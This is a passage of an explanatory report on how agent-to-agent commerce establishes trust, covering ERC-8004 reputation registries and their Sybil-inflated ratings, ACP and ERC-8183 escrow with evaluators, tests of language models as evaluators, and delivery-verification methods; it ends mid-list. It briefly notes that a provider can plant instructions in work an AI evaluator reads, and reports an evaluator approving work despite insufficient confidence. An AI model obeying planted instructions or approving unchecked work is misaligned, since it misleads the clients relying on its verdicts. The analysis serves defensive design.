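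An agent's identity is a numbered token that its owner can sell or give away. A rating is a number, possibly negative, with tags such as "uptime" or "revenue" for what it measures. Quicknode (2026), which runs an explorer for the registries, points out that the contract takes the reviewer's address from the transaction, so nobody can post a rating from an account they don't control. A reviewer can withdraw a rating but not erase it. Anyone can attach a reply, for instance to show that the agent gave a refund.

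In the first draft, a seller authorised the client to rate it when accepting a task. Ethereum's late-2025 draft kept this step and limited ratings to between 0 and 100. The deployed contract has neither restriction. Requiring authorisation would have stopped rivals from rating a seller that had never worked for them, but the seller could still have authorised its own spare accounts to rate it.

The validation registry is for work too valuable to trust to ratings. The proposers gave medical diagnosis as an example of a high-stakes task and ordering pizza as a low-stakes one. A validator might repeat the computation or check a cryptographic proof, and the registry would record its verdict. Whatever system the validator belongs to handles penalties for false verdicts. The official release still lacks this registry. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found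 none on the three main blockchains they studied up to 13 May 2026, and Singh reported in September that the registry's developers had withdrawn it for rework. Developers currently have to arrange validation for high-stakes tasks with a separate provider.

### Consulting the registries before a purchase

Suppose an agent is to buy a $5 market report from a seller it has never dealt with. In the sequence Singh describes, it searches the identity registry for agents that offer such reports, reads a candidate's registration file and looks up the candidate's ratings and any validations. If these meet its requirements, it contacts the seller at the address in the file and pays through x402. Afterwards it posts a rating that cites the payment.

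The reputation contract has a function that averages an agent's ratings, but the caller must list the reviewers to include. The proposers added this requirement because anyone can skew an unfiltered average with ratings from Sybil identities. A buyer therefore has to decide which reviewers to trust before it can use the average to judge a seller. A careless buyer can get around the requirement by fetching and supplying the full list of the agent's reviewers.

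Other services can do some of the filtering. Quicknode's explorer calculates a score using only ratings that are between 0 and 100 and have a main tag on its list of score-like tags. This excludes a rating of minus one million, but not a false rating of 100.

### What a registration commits an agent to

An owner who registers an agent does not put down a deposit or promise a price or standard of work. According to the late-2025 draft, the registry cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. The owner can rewrite the registration file or replace the model behind the agent, so the old ratings then describe a different system. The owner can also sell the identity with its ratings attached, so Singh advises buyers to check for changes of ownership.

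An agent's owner cannot delete bad ratings but can abandon them by registering the agent again or moving it to another blockchain, because each blockchain has its own registries. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found practically no correlation (0.05).

A good reputation could still work like a bond, since an agent that cheats may lose the future business its ratings would have brought. But the agent's owner loses no more than it would cost to build an equally convincing record under a new name. If false ratings are cheap, even thousands of good ratings amount to only a small bond.

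### Who registered, and who rated them

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the linked files, recorded transaction fees and gathered payments that had the technical form of x402.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
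| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000 had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents had no link to a file. The number of agents in operation may be lower than 12,000, because the researchers counted the services declared in the files without testing whether they worked, although the paper's abstract calls these services "live".

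People may reserve an identity before they build the agent, so an empty registration isn't necessarily deceptive. Platforms also register agents in bulk for their users. Nookplot, for example, registered 6,975 on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. But the total number of registrations is a poor measure of how many different agents exist, because one description of a trading agent appears, with minor variations, in 49,187 of them.

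The researchers looked for Sybil identities by tracing the first payment into each reviewer's account. A new account needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it the first amount. The researchers flagged reviewers whose payments led back to the same original funder, on one blockchain or across several. They did not count smart contracts as funders, because many unrelated people may receive money through the same contract.

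The rule can wrongly flag honest reviewers. Exchanges commonly pay out withdrawals from ordinary accounts, so two strangers who bought their first ether at the same exchange could look like one person. It can also miss real groups. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts, and each gave a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one of these accounts then became inactive. The researchers found this group only by tracing the operator behind the contract.

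The behaviour of the largest flagged groups supports the researchers' suspicions more strongly than the shared funding does. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. They gave a score of 70 in 73 per cent of their ratings and posted 6,295 ratings in a single day. Independent customers probably wouldn't behave like this, but a company testing agents automatically might.

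For agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, the researchers compared scores with and without the flagged ratings, which raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. Deliberate promotion seems most likely on Ethereum, where 81 per cent of rated agents with a valid registration file and a service had flagged ratings, and the median increase among them was 15.9 points. On Base, flagged reviewers rated almost every agent, including more than 11,000 that had no registration file for a customer to read.

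The paper's abstract gives the shares of agents left without ratings as 15.5, 72.3 and 89.4 per cent, slightly different from the detailed results used in the table above. With either set of figures, most rated agents on two of the three blockchains would have no score left. A separate analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, likewise finds that registered agents rarely rate one another.

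### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating should meet before anyone relies on it, and conclude that ERC-8004's ratings meet none of them:

- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A small number of dishonest reviewers cannot move the average wherever they like.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
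- Manipulating the average costs more than it could bring in.

Ratings aren't always comparable, because reviewers choose what the number measures. On Base, 732 records tagged "revenues" had a median of 1,661.5, apparently dollars, while all 2,946 records tagged "trade" were zero. Even ratings with the same tag can use different scales. On Ethereum, some reviewers used "review" for a score out of 5 and others for a score out of 100.

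The second fails because the contract places almost no limit on the size of a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with average *m*, one more rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

A buyer could ignore ratings outside the range from 0 to 100, as Quicknode does. An attacker would then need several ratings of 100 to raise an average to *t*, namely

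*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*),

rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 70 would need 20 more to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that it takes less. Among tags that seemed to use the 100-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer.

On the third condition, at least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain cited neither a payment nor a specific task. Some reviewers might have been real customers who didn't attach proof, so the researchers checked whether Base reviewers had ever made a USDC payment of the kind x402 uses. Only 6.2 per cent had, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings. The researchers say the rest certainly made no x402 purchase, but this is slightly too strong, because a customer could pay from one account and post the rating from another.

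Even the ratings with proof of payment are hard to interpret. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 per cent of these, the same share as among ratings without evidence. The paper warns that the contract doesn't check the payment field, so reviewers can write anything in it. But 669 of the 770 ratings with proof gave an x402 serial number, which the researchers could match to a real transfer. Nearly all these transfers went into one escrow contract shared by every seller on the Agent Commerce Protocol, so the ledger doesn't show whether the rated agent got the money. The reviewers may have been sellers buying from themselves, or customers whose accounts the same platform had funded.

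### What a false reputation costs

The median fee for a rating on Base was $0.0027, so 1,000 false ratings would cost about $2.70. They would cost about $4.20 on BNB Smart Chain and $55 on Ethereum. Posting them from 1,000 different accounts would add the fees for funding each account.

At that price, the risk of losing a good reputation does little to deter cheating. The seller of $5 market reports could cheat one customer, abandon its identity, buy 1,000 perfect ratings for a new one, and have $2.30 left before the other fees. This assumes that buyers look only at the average and number of ratings. A buyer who also wanted a two-year history would be harder to fool, though a seller could prepare several identities in advance or buy an old one.

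Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a false rating with what agents earn. Among Base agents to which they could attribute at least one payment, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of one rating. Manipulation is therefore cheap relative to earnings, but past income is a rough guide to how much an attacker would gain. With earnings this low, faking a reputation may also bring in little, which might be one reason so much of the flagged activity looks automated rather than aimed at particular buyers.

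If the contract accepted ratings only from accounts that had paid the agent for a $5 report, an outsider would have to spend $5,000 to post 1,000 ratings. The seller could post them for far less by buying from itself. It would send $5 to an account it controls, buy a report, post a rating and send the money on to the next account. The ledger would record $5,000 in sales, all paid for with the same $5. Wang and colleagues measured an average settlement fee of 0.17 cents for x402. At that rate, the 1,000 purchases would add $1.70, bringing the total to about $4.40 before the cost of moving the money between accounts. In x402 the facilitator pays the settlement fee, so the seller might not have to pay the $1.70.

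Requiring payment therefore protects an agent against attacks by rivals much better than it protects buyers against self-promotion. A rival would have to pay its victim $5 for each bad rating. To make self-promotion expensive, some of each payment must go to a party that won't return it to the seller. If a marketplace kept 10 per cent, a seller that bought from itself 1,000 times would pay $500 in commission, but honest sellers would pay the same rate on every sale.

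### Proposed repairs and the proposers' answer

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations. The first concerns identities: the standard should define a single test for whether an agent is live, and search tools should hide those that fail it. The other five concern ratings:

- A public list should fix the unit and permitted range of each tag, and the contract should reject values outside that range.
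- The contract should offer a median or a trimmed average, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Each rating should refer to a verifiable interaction, or at least the contract should record whether it does.
- Influence should cost more when more money depends on the score. Reviewers could deposit a stake that they lose if a dispute goes against them, or ratings could count in proportion to payments.
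- A default filter should group reviewers by funder or verified identity, limit each group's influence and bar accounts that the agent's owner has funded from rating it.

Some of these measures depend on others. A median resists one extreme rating, but an attacker can still control it by outnumbering the honest reviewers. The average rated agent on Base has 4.3 ratings, so five false ones, costing 1.35 cents in total, would usually be enough. The median therefore also needs the limit on ratings from groups of accounts that share a funding source. That limit would encourage attackers to fund their accounts from different sources, and honest customers of the same exchange might have to share a single allowance of ratings.

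Requiring stakes avoids the need to work out who controls which account. Sun, Xiong and colleagues' 2026 survey of agent infrastructure, also titled *SoK*, gives the example of Kleros, a dispute-resolution service that selects jurors in proportion to their stakes. Splitting a stake among many accounts gives its owner no extra weight. But richer participants get more influence, and somebody has to judge whether a rating was false before its author can lose the stake for it.

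The researchers sent their main findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after receiving comments, which they do not quote. The proposers had already acknowledged in the late-2025 draft that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputations of fake agents. They said their contribution was to make ratings public in a common format, and they expected others to build systems for judging the reviewers. Singh defends the standard in the same way. One project, Helixa, already ignores the contract's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. The defence is fair for ERC-8004 as a public record, but Xiong and colleagues found no established system for rating the reviewers, so a buyer's agent has to choose its own way to filter the ratings.

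## Agent Commerce Protocol and ERC-8183: escrow with an evaluator

A buyer that cannot rely on a seller's ratings can hold back payment until someone has checked the work. Virtuals Protocol, the platform on which AIXBT's developers built their agent, has a system for this called the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), which is unrelated to OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol. Four Pillars' *ACP the Future of Agentic Division of Labour* dates its launch to February 2025. In ACP, a client agent puts the price of a job into escrow, and a provider agent does the work. An evaluator then decides whether the money goes to the provider or back to the client.

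### One job through ACP

Virtuals Protocol's *ACP Fund Transfer v2 Integration Flows Use Cases* gives the example of a provider that invests other agents' money. It charges 5 to open a position and 5 to close it, presumably in USDC. The document lists no commission, so these are prices before any fee. A client with 1,000 USDC to invest would go through six steps:

1. **Request.** The client finds the offer in ACP's catalogue and states the amount, the token and a conservative, moderate or aggressive strategy.
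2. **Agreed terms.** The provider proposes a price of 5 USDC. If the client finds this too high, it can decline to fund the job and keep its money.
3. **Funding.** The client pays 5 USDC into a smart contract. The provider cannot take the money yet.
4. **Submission.** The provider opens the position and reports that it has done so.
5. **Verdict.** In the guide that SkillsMP's *ACP CLI* reproduces, the client approves or rejects the result. Google Cloud's *Virtuals Protocol* describes a separate evaluator agent that makes this decision. Virtuals marks the evaluation stage as optional.
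6. **Release or refund.** According to Implexa's *Virtuals Protocol ACP*, the job ends as completed, rejected or expired, and the protocol handles the payment automatically.

The client sometimes has to pay before agreeing on terms. In printmoneylab's *ACP Agent — Episode 4* (2026), a developer describes a test job in which the client's opening request immediately locked its one-cent payment. A seller that ignored such a request would tie up the client's money without having agreed to anything.

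### The rules of ERC-8183

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Ethereum standard for jobs of this kind. It was submitted on 25 February 2026 and is still a draft. Davide Crapis, who also helped write ERC-8004, wrote it with Bryan Lim, Tay Weixiong and Chooi Zuhwa. Lim and Tay seem, from their account names, to work for Virtuals.

The client names an evaluator and a deadline when it creates a job. It can name the provider then or later. The evaluator can be a person's account, an agent, a smart contract or the client itself. A job is always in one of six states:

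| State | Who can act | Where the money is | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Client or provider sets the price; client funds or cancels the job | With the client | The sample contract no longer accepts funding |
| Funded | Provider submits work; evaluator can reject | In escrow | Anyone can trigger a refund |
| Submitted | Evaluator approves or rejects | In escrow | Anyone can trigger a refund |
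| Completed | Nobody | With the provider, less fees | No change |
| Rejected | Nobody | With the client | No change |
| Expired | Nobody | With the client | No change |

After funding the job, the client cannot cancel it alone, so it cannot withdraw its money when the provider has nearly finished. The provider can abandon the job at any time and lose only the payment, because it posts no deposit. When the provider submits work, the contract stores a short reference, such as a fingerprint of a file, but never reads the file itself.

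If the evaluator does nothing, the money returns to the client once the deadline passes and someone requests the refund, even if the provider has delivered good work. The survey *SoK* finds that neither ACP nor ERC-8183 gives the provider an established way to be paid if the evaluator doesn't respond.

In the sample contract that accompanies the proposal, the approval function does not check the time, so the evaluator can still approve work after the deadline until somebody triggers the refund. *SoK* tested the unchanged contract on a simulated blockchain, and it paid in 8 of 12 late cases. A client that wants its money back should therefore claim it promptly.

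ERC-8183 covers much less than ACP. It has a function for setting the price, but no catalogue and no messages for negotiating. It requires an evaluator for every job, whereas ACP makes evaluation optional. Anyone can deploy a contract that follows the standard without joining Virtuals' marketplace.

### Optional extensions

The client can attach a hook to a job. A hook is a separate smart contract that runs before and after most steps. It might refuse providers with poor ratings or post a rating when the job ends. It can block any step except the refund after the deadline, which Crapis and colleagues exempted so that a faulty hook could not trap the client's money.

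ERC-8183 advises clients to inspect hooks carefully, but providers have at least as much reason to do so. A hook that blocked every submission would leave the provider unpaid and return the money to the client, who chose the hook. The sample contract reduces this risk by accepting only hooks that its administrator has approved.

One of the proposal's example hooks handles jobs in which the provider needs the client's capital. Suppose a client pays 5 USDC to have 1,000 USDC exchanged for DAI, another dollar stablecoin. When the client funds the job, the 5 USDC goes into escrow, but the hook sends the 1,000 USDC straight to the provider. The provider must deposit 1,000 DAI before it can submit its work, and the client receives the DAI when the evaluator approves.

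This works if the exchange succeeds. If the evaluator rejects the job or the deadline passes, however, the hook returns the DAI to the provider, and the client gets back only its 5 USDC. A provider could even skip the deposit, let the job expire and keep the 1,000 USDC, because nothing in the example makes it return the capital. It would lose only its fee. To deter this, the provider would have to post collateral before receiving the money, as *Quantifying Trust* proposes.

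ACP's investment example raises a similar problem because opening and closing the position are separate jobs. The escrow for the opening job may already have paid out when the client asks for its money back. A participant in the *ERC-8183* forum discussion made much the same point and suggested supporting linked jobs.

### What the administrator can change

The sample contract can deduct a platform fee and an evaluator fee from the provider's payment. The proposal sets no rates, but if the fees were 2 and 3 per cent, a 100 USDC job would pay 95 USDC to the provider, 2 to the platform and 3 to the evaluator.

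The administrator can change the rates while a job is under way, and the contract applies whatever rates are in force when the evaluator approves. The two fees together are capped only at 100 per cent, so a provider that accepted the job expecting 95 USDC could end up with nothing. The administrator can also replace the contract's code, including the rules for money already in escrow. An operator could give up these powers or share them among several keyholders, but the provider would need to check this before starting work.

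The proposal's text requires the client to state the price it expects when it funds the job, and the payment fails if the price has changed. The sample contract also omits this check, so the provider could raise the price just before the client's payment goes through. A client that had allowed the contract to withdraw up to 1,000 USDC could have all of it locked in a 5 USDC job, though the provider would still need the evaluator's approval to collect it.

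### When the evaluator is the client

The contract carries out the evaluator's verdict whether or not the verdict is right. ERC-8183 (Crapis et al.) acknowledges in its security notes that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and it provides no appeal.

A client can name itself as evaluator, which avoids paying a third party and suits small jobs but removes the provider's main protection. The evaluator can reject a funded job at any time, even before the provider submits work, so a client with both roles can take its money back at will. It can also wait for the work, inspect it, then reject it and keep a copy without paying. An ordinary x402 purchase carries the opposite risk, that the seller takes the money and delivers nothing.

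The provider still benefits from knowing that the money exists, and a client that wants to hire it again has a reason to be fair. The public record of a rejection helps the provider less. Crapis and colleagues suggest that systems for rating agents treat a rejection as negative or neutral for the provider, depending on the reason and on who rejected the work. Unless those systems give less weight to clients' verdicts, a dishonest client could refuse to pay the provider and also damage its reputation.

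### When the evaluator's fee depends on approval

Appointing a third party as evaluator doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the sample contract pays the evaluator only if it approves the work. In the 100 USDC job, the evaluator would earn 3 USDC for approving the work unread and nothing for rejecting it after a careful check.

The client chooses the evaluator, so an evaluator that approves everything may lose future business. That risk restrains an established evaluator much more than a new one. A provider that has done no work would gain 95 USDC from approval and could offer most of it as a bribe. The client could also bribe the evaluator to reject good work, since it would get its 100 USDC back. Any bribe above 3 USDC would exceed the evaluator's fee for approving.

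Paying the evaluator the same fee for either verdict would remove its built-in reason to approve. But the client would then pay the fee even when refunded, getting back perhaps 97 USDC instead of 100. A flat fee also would not prevent bribes.

ACP has a separate test that the seller pays for. In printmoneylab's *ACP Agent — Episode 5* (2026), the developer pays an automated bot $0.10 to check his agent before Virtuals lists it as a "graduated" seller. The bot sends valid and invalid requests and reports a pass or a fail. His agent failed four times, so the payment evidently did not bias the result in his favor. The bot apparently charges whether the agent passes or fails, and the Virtuals team does its own review afterwards.

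### When the evaluator is a language model

A language model can judge work that no simple program can check, at a cost low enough for small jobs. *SoK* tested how well 14 models do this, using 120 answers to users' requests from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people scored answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. It counted the 48 answers scored 3 or 4 as acceptable and the other 72 as unacceptable. Each model scored the answers without seeing the human scores, and a score of at least 3 counted as approval.

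The results for four models show how a stricter evaluator also turns away more good work:

| Model | Unacceptable answers approved | Acceptable answers approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 79% | 92% | 12.5 points |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 39% | 65% | 26 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26% | 60% | 34 points |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 22% | 48% | 26 points |

The provider's gain from doing the job well depends on the last column. If Qwen3.5 9B evaluated a 5 USDC job at these rates, good work would earn 3.02 USDC on average and bad work 1.32. A provider interested only in this payment would do good work only if the extra cost were less than 1.70 USDC. With Qwen3.5 2B as the evaluator, the limit would be about 0.63 USDC.

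These figures are not error rates for agent commerce in general. The boundary between scores of 2 and 3 is debatable, real jobs may not resemble this sample, and larger models might do better. But nobody wrote these answers to deceive an evaluator, whereas a provider can plant instructions in the text the evaluator reads, much as players did with Freysa.

Sometimes the evaluator returned no usable decision. This happened with GLM-5.3 for 39 answers, in 38 cases because it reached its output limit before finishing. Under ERC-8183, a missing decision leads to a refund when the deadline passes. The researchers fed the decisions of all the models and two committees into the escrow contract, which carried out every one correctly. They then added a rule that recovered scores from badly formatted replies. The rule left the models' judgements unchanged but turned 91 refunds at the deadline into 67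 payments and 24 rejections. Forty of the new payments were for unacceptable answers.

Adding a second model helped very little. Requiring both Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B to approve reduced the number of unacceptable answers approved from 19 to 17. Those two were stopped only because Gemma gave no usable vote, and it approved the other 17. Adding a third model, Ministral 3 3B, cut the number to 13 when all three had to approve but raised it to 34 when a majority was enough.

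More evaluators help most when their mistakes are independent. If *n* evaluators are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation *ρ*, *SoK* calculates that averaging their votes reduces random error only as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent evaluators would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten evaluators are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

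### Stakes, random selection and abstention

For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues recommend choosing evaluators by reputation or making them post a stake. ERC-8004's ratings are too cheap to fake for reputation to offer much protection at present. *SoK* works out how large a stake would need to be. If a briber gains *g* from a false approval, needs *t* evaluators to approve, and each loses its stake with probability *q* for voting falsely, each stake must exceed

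*g* / (*tq*).

If the briber stands to gain 100 USDC and the system catches half of all false votes, a single evaluator would need to stake more than 200 USDC, or three evaluators more than about 67 USDC each. The formula assumes that honest evaluators reject bad work and that somebody can prove a vote was false. Such proof may be impossible for a poem or a business plan, in which case no stake is large enough.

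A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* proposes selecting evaluators pseudo-randomly, with better odds for those who stake more, so that the client cannot pick a friendly one. New evaluators would also have to wait before taking jobs, which would make disposable identities less practical. The standard could support this, since the evaluator named in a job may be a contract that collects other parties' verdicts, but doesn't require it.

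Penalising evaluators for staying silent can also push them to guess. Participants in the thread on *ERC-8183* discuss a job in which an evaluator rated its own confidence "insufficient" but approved the work anyway. Its only alternatives were to reject the work or lose some of its stake when the job expired. The participants consider letting evaluators abstain or pass the job to someone else. Either would be better than a guess, provided the deadline left enough time for another evaluator to decide.

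### How much agents use these escrows

The on-chain evidence about ACP is indirect. It comes from payments into ACP's escrow that Xiong and colleagues matched to ratings on Base. Suspected Sybil identities wrote most of those ratings, so the payments are weak evidence of independent customers. The sample also excludes clients that posted no rating.

Blockworks' *Virtuals* has a subscriber-only chart of the number of ACP jobs over time. It counts jobs that clients started, whether or not the provider was paid. Some jobs are tests. For example, the developer behind printmoneylab's posts used his own buyer agent to test his own seller agent.

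Virtuals claims over 18,000 agents in *Virtuals Protocol Launches First Revenue Network to Expand Agent-to-Agent AI Commerce*, a press release carried by SalesTechStar. That figure counts agents whether or not they have completed a job for somebody else. None of these sources gives an independent figure for the total value of ACP jobs, the share completed or rejected, or the number of independent agents trading with each other.

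Virtuals also gives sellers a reason to inflate their sales. Forkast's *The Machine as Buyer* reports that Virtuals offers $1 million a month in incentives to agents that earn revenue, and warns that this can make simulated commerce profitable. A company that hired its own agents would lose only the platform's fee, or $20,000 on $1 million of jobs at the illustrative 2 per cent rate.

A high completion rate would not show that the work was good. *SoK* points out that an approval looks the same on the ledger whether the evaluator checked a satisfactory file or approved a useless one. ERC-8183 has no dispute stage, so its records can show how often evaluators reject work but not how often providers consider a rejection unfair.

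ERC-8183 appears to be in the early stages of use. In the *ERC-8183* thread, a developer from CardZero describes a beta version and advises users to keep less than $100 in each wallet until outside auditors have examined it. Another participant calls it the first production deployment they know of. The CardZero developer also suggests that wallets refuse to fund jobs due in less than a day, because short deadlines can make a client's failure look like the provider's. The sample contract allows deadlines as short as just over five minutes.

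## Checking that a service was delivered before escrow pays

An escrow that relies on an evaluator is only as reliable as the evaluator's verdict. Other methods replace some of that judgement with evidence that a program can check. Their limits come from an older problem called fair exchange, in which two strangers want to swap digital items, such as a payment and a file, so that either both receive the other's item or neither does.

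### Why two strangers need a third party

Pagnia and Gärtner showed in 1999 that two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange without a third party they both trust. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) calls this "a foundational truth". *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) traces the limit to Cleve's more general theorem about fairness in two-party protocols.

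A rough argument shows why. Before the first message, neither side can obtain the other's item, and after the last one both can. Each message helps only the side that receives it, so at some point one side has everything it needs while the other still lacks something. The side that has everything can stop there. Adding more messages moves that point but cannot remove it.

Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) found no solution without a party that everyone trusts in advance, even assuming a network with predictable timing. Paying in small instalments, like those in x402's batch settlement, limits the loss, but it suits a stream of one-cent requests much better than a single report, which may be worth little until it is complete.

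*Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) explains that a smart contract can take over part of the third party's role, so the two sides don't have to trust any single person or company. But besides holding the money, the third party must check that what was delivered matches what was agreed. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, includes in its definition a function that takes an item and a description and returns "true" only if they match. In its example, two people agree to swap digital identity cards, but one sends the day's weather forecast instead. If the third party merely forwarded both files, the swap would go through and the honest person would be cheated.

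This check is still needed when both parties make large deposits. In NashX, a scheme for Bitcoin, both parties deposit more than the trade is worth, and a default can destroy both deposits. *FileBounty* (2020) objects that the scheme is open to extortion. For example, a seller could demand extra money by threatening to let both deposits be destroyed, and the buyer might lose less by paying.

### Six kinds of evidence

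Suppose a client wants two jobs done. The first is to convert a table of prices to another file format using a published program, so only one output is correct. The second is to write a market report based on the table.

*Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) proposes a contract that holds deposits from both sides and stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of the file for sale. If the buyer complains, the contract uses the hash to decide whose deposit to return. In another system, FairSwap, the seller sends the encrypted file off the blockchain, then publishes the key through a contract that settles any complaint. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* calls FairSwap's security essentially optimal, since the buyer gets the goods if and only if the seller gets the money. Both schemes suit files whose correct content is already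 specified, but nobody knows the hash of the conversion job's output until somebody has done the conversion.

Re-execution avoids this difficulty because a checker runs the same program on the same input and compares the results. A zero-knowledge proof can replace the second run. It shows mathematically that a stated program produced the output, and the checker can verify it without repeating the work. *SoK* warns that the proof may take too long or cost too much to produce.

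A signed record of a web session shows where data came from. An ordinary encrypted connection leaves no such evidence, because the website and its visitor share the same secret keys and the visitor could forge the record afterwards. Tools such as TLSNotary add a notary that holds part of the visitor's keys during the session, so the visitor could forge the record only with the notary's help.

Isolated hardware runs a program out of reach of the computer's owner and signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code. The client has to trust the manufacturer's keys and assume there are no exploitable flaws. Repairing a flaw can also delay or block attestations, according to *SoK*. An honest provider would then be left without its evidence.

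A judging model or panel reads the work and gives an opinion. With payment unless disputed, the contract pays after a set period if nobody objects. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner used the same idea in an earlier exchange protocol, where a third party acts only when someone cheats or crashes. Payment unless disputed makes ordinary jobs cheap, but at least one honest challenger must be watching, notice the fault and have the money to dispute it.

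| Evidence | Converted file | Market report |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | Shows the file is correct, if someone already knows the right hash | Shows only which file the provider sent |
| Re-execution | Shows whether the output is correct | May produce a different report, and a match would not make it a good one |
| Signed web session | Shows which site the original table came from | Shows which site the quoted prices came from |
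| Isolated hardware | Shows that the agreed converter processed the table | Shows that a named model received a named prompt |
| Judging model or panel | Less reliable than comparing two files | Gives an opinion on quality |
| Payment unless disputed | A challenger can prove an error by repeating the conversion | A challenger can object, but somebody then has to judge |

### Why quality is harder to prove than execution

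Most of these methods can verify that the first job was done, but not the second. In the first, the client wants whatever the agreed converter produces, so proof that the converter ran correctly is also proof that the provider did the job. With the report, the client wants useful analysis, and an attestation that a certain model wrote the text doesn't show whether the analysis is useful.

The client could write some of its requirements as conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum of 1,500 words, prices that match the table and correct percentages. These conditions would exclude an empty file, but a provider could meet all of them with a report that contains nothing of interest. Alternatively, the client could pay for one run of a named model on a named prompt. Isolated hardware could then prove that the provider delivered everything it agreed to, but the client would bear the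 risk of a poor result.

A client who checks the report by reading it before paying could keep a copy and refuse to pay. *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* addresses a related problem by letting a seller advertise a restricted preview while the original stays private. A preview of the first page would show the writing style and perhaps some of the argument, but not whether the analysis on page ten is sound. If the report contains a forecast, it may be months after the escrow has paid before anyone knows how good it was.

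### Tests of failed and substituted deliveries

Even a job with one correct answer can go wrong if the payment system ignores evidence of whether the work was done. *SoK* tested this with the official x402 software on a local Ethereum network, using a service that calculates a document's hash. The researchers caused failures at chosen points and recorded whether money moved and whether the service did the work.

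By default, the service does the work before payment settles. The researchers made settlement fail twice in this order, and both times the service did the work unpaid but withheld the response. When they had the buyer pay first, the service no longer worked unpaid. But the service failed after payment in two cases, and both times the buyer received nothing, even after retrying.

The tests also included a substitution between two equally priced resources. A payment meant for one could buy the other, whichever order the system used. Having the buyer sign a description of the request along with the payment prevented this. The signature didn't protect a buyer whose service failed, because it identified the purchase without making the seller deliver. The tests covered only one substitution and two cases of each other failure, so they show what can happen but not how often.

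A second set of tests used the ERC-8183 escrow and jobs to calculate the hashes of four documents. The researchers created 12 incorrect submissions and 16 correct ones, and scripted the evaluator to behave badly in some cases. They compared three ways of deciding whether to pay before the deadline:

| How the escrow decides | Incorrect work paid | Correct work paid |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts the evaluator's word | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
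| It recalculates the hash, but only the evaluator can start the check | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| It recalculates the hash, and the provider can start the check | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The first row reflects a scripted evaluator, so it is not an error rate. The second row shows that even with a perfect check available, half the correct work went unpaid when the evaluator would not use it. Letting the provider start the check solved this, as long as the provider did so before the deadline and could pay the fee.

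That fee can be substantial. Ordinary approval used 81,523 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation, while recalculating the hash used 247,870 to 1,702,640 units for documents of about 6 to 42 kilobytes. If a unit costs 20 billionths of an ether and an ether costs $2,000, approval costs $3.26 and recalculating the hash costs $9.91 to $68. Converting a table on the blockchain could easily cost more, since hashing is simple. It is usually more sensible to let challengers repeat the work on their own computers and use the blockchain only for disputes, or to use a cheaper network.

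The researchers also had eight language models do hashing jobs with software tools. The tools returned the correct hash in all 64 attempts, but only 55 final answers followed the required format. Qwen3.5 4B got all eight hashes right but formatted none correctly, so an escrow that enforced the format would have refunded the client every time. After the researchers relaxed the format rule, all 64 answers were usable. They then replaced either the submitted hash or the record of the input. An escrow that relied on the evaluator's approval alone paid in all 128 cases, while one that checked the work paid in none.

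### A402: a payment that reveals the result

*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) is designed to make execution, payment and delivery inseparable, so that no evaluator has to approve each purchase. (This Li is not the first author of the x402 attack study.) The client first locks a deposit in a channel, which allows many payments between one opening and one closing transaction on the blockchain. A program called the vault manages the channel for the client. The vault and the seller's service both run in isolated hardware and register attestations of their code.

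The design relies on adaptor signatures. An adaptor signature starts out incomplete, and a particular secret number completes it. In the version that A402 uses, completing the signature essentially means adding the secret to one of the signature's numbers. Anyone who has both the incomplete and the complete version can therefore subtract one from the other and learn the secret. A purchase has four steps:

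1. The vault sends the client's request to the seller and sets aside the price. If no reply arrives in time, it releases the money.
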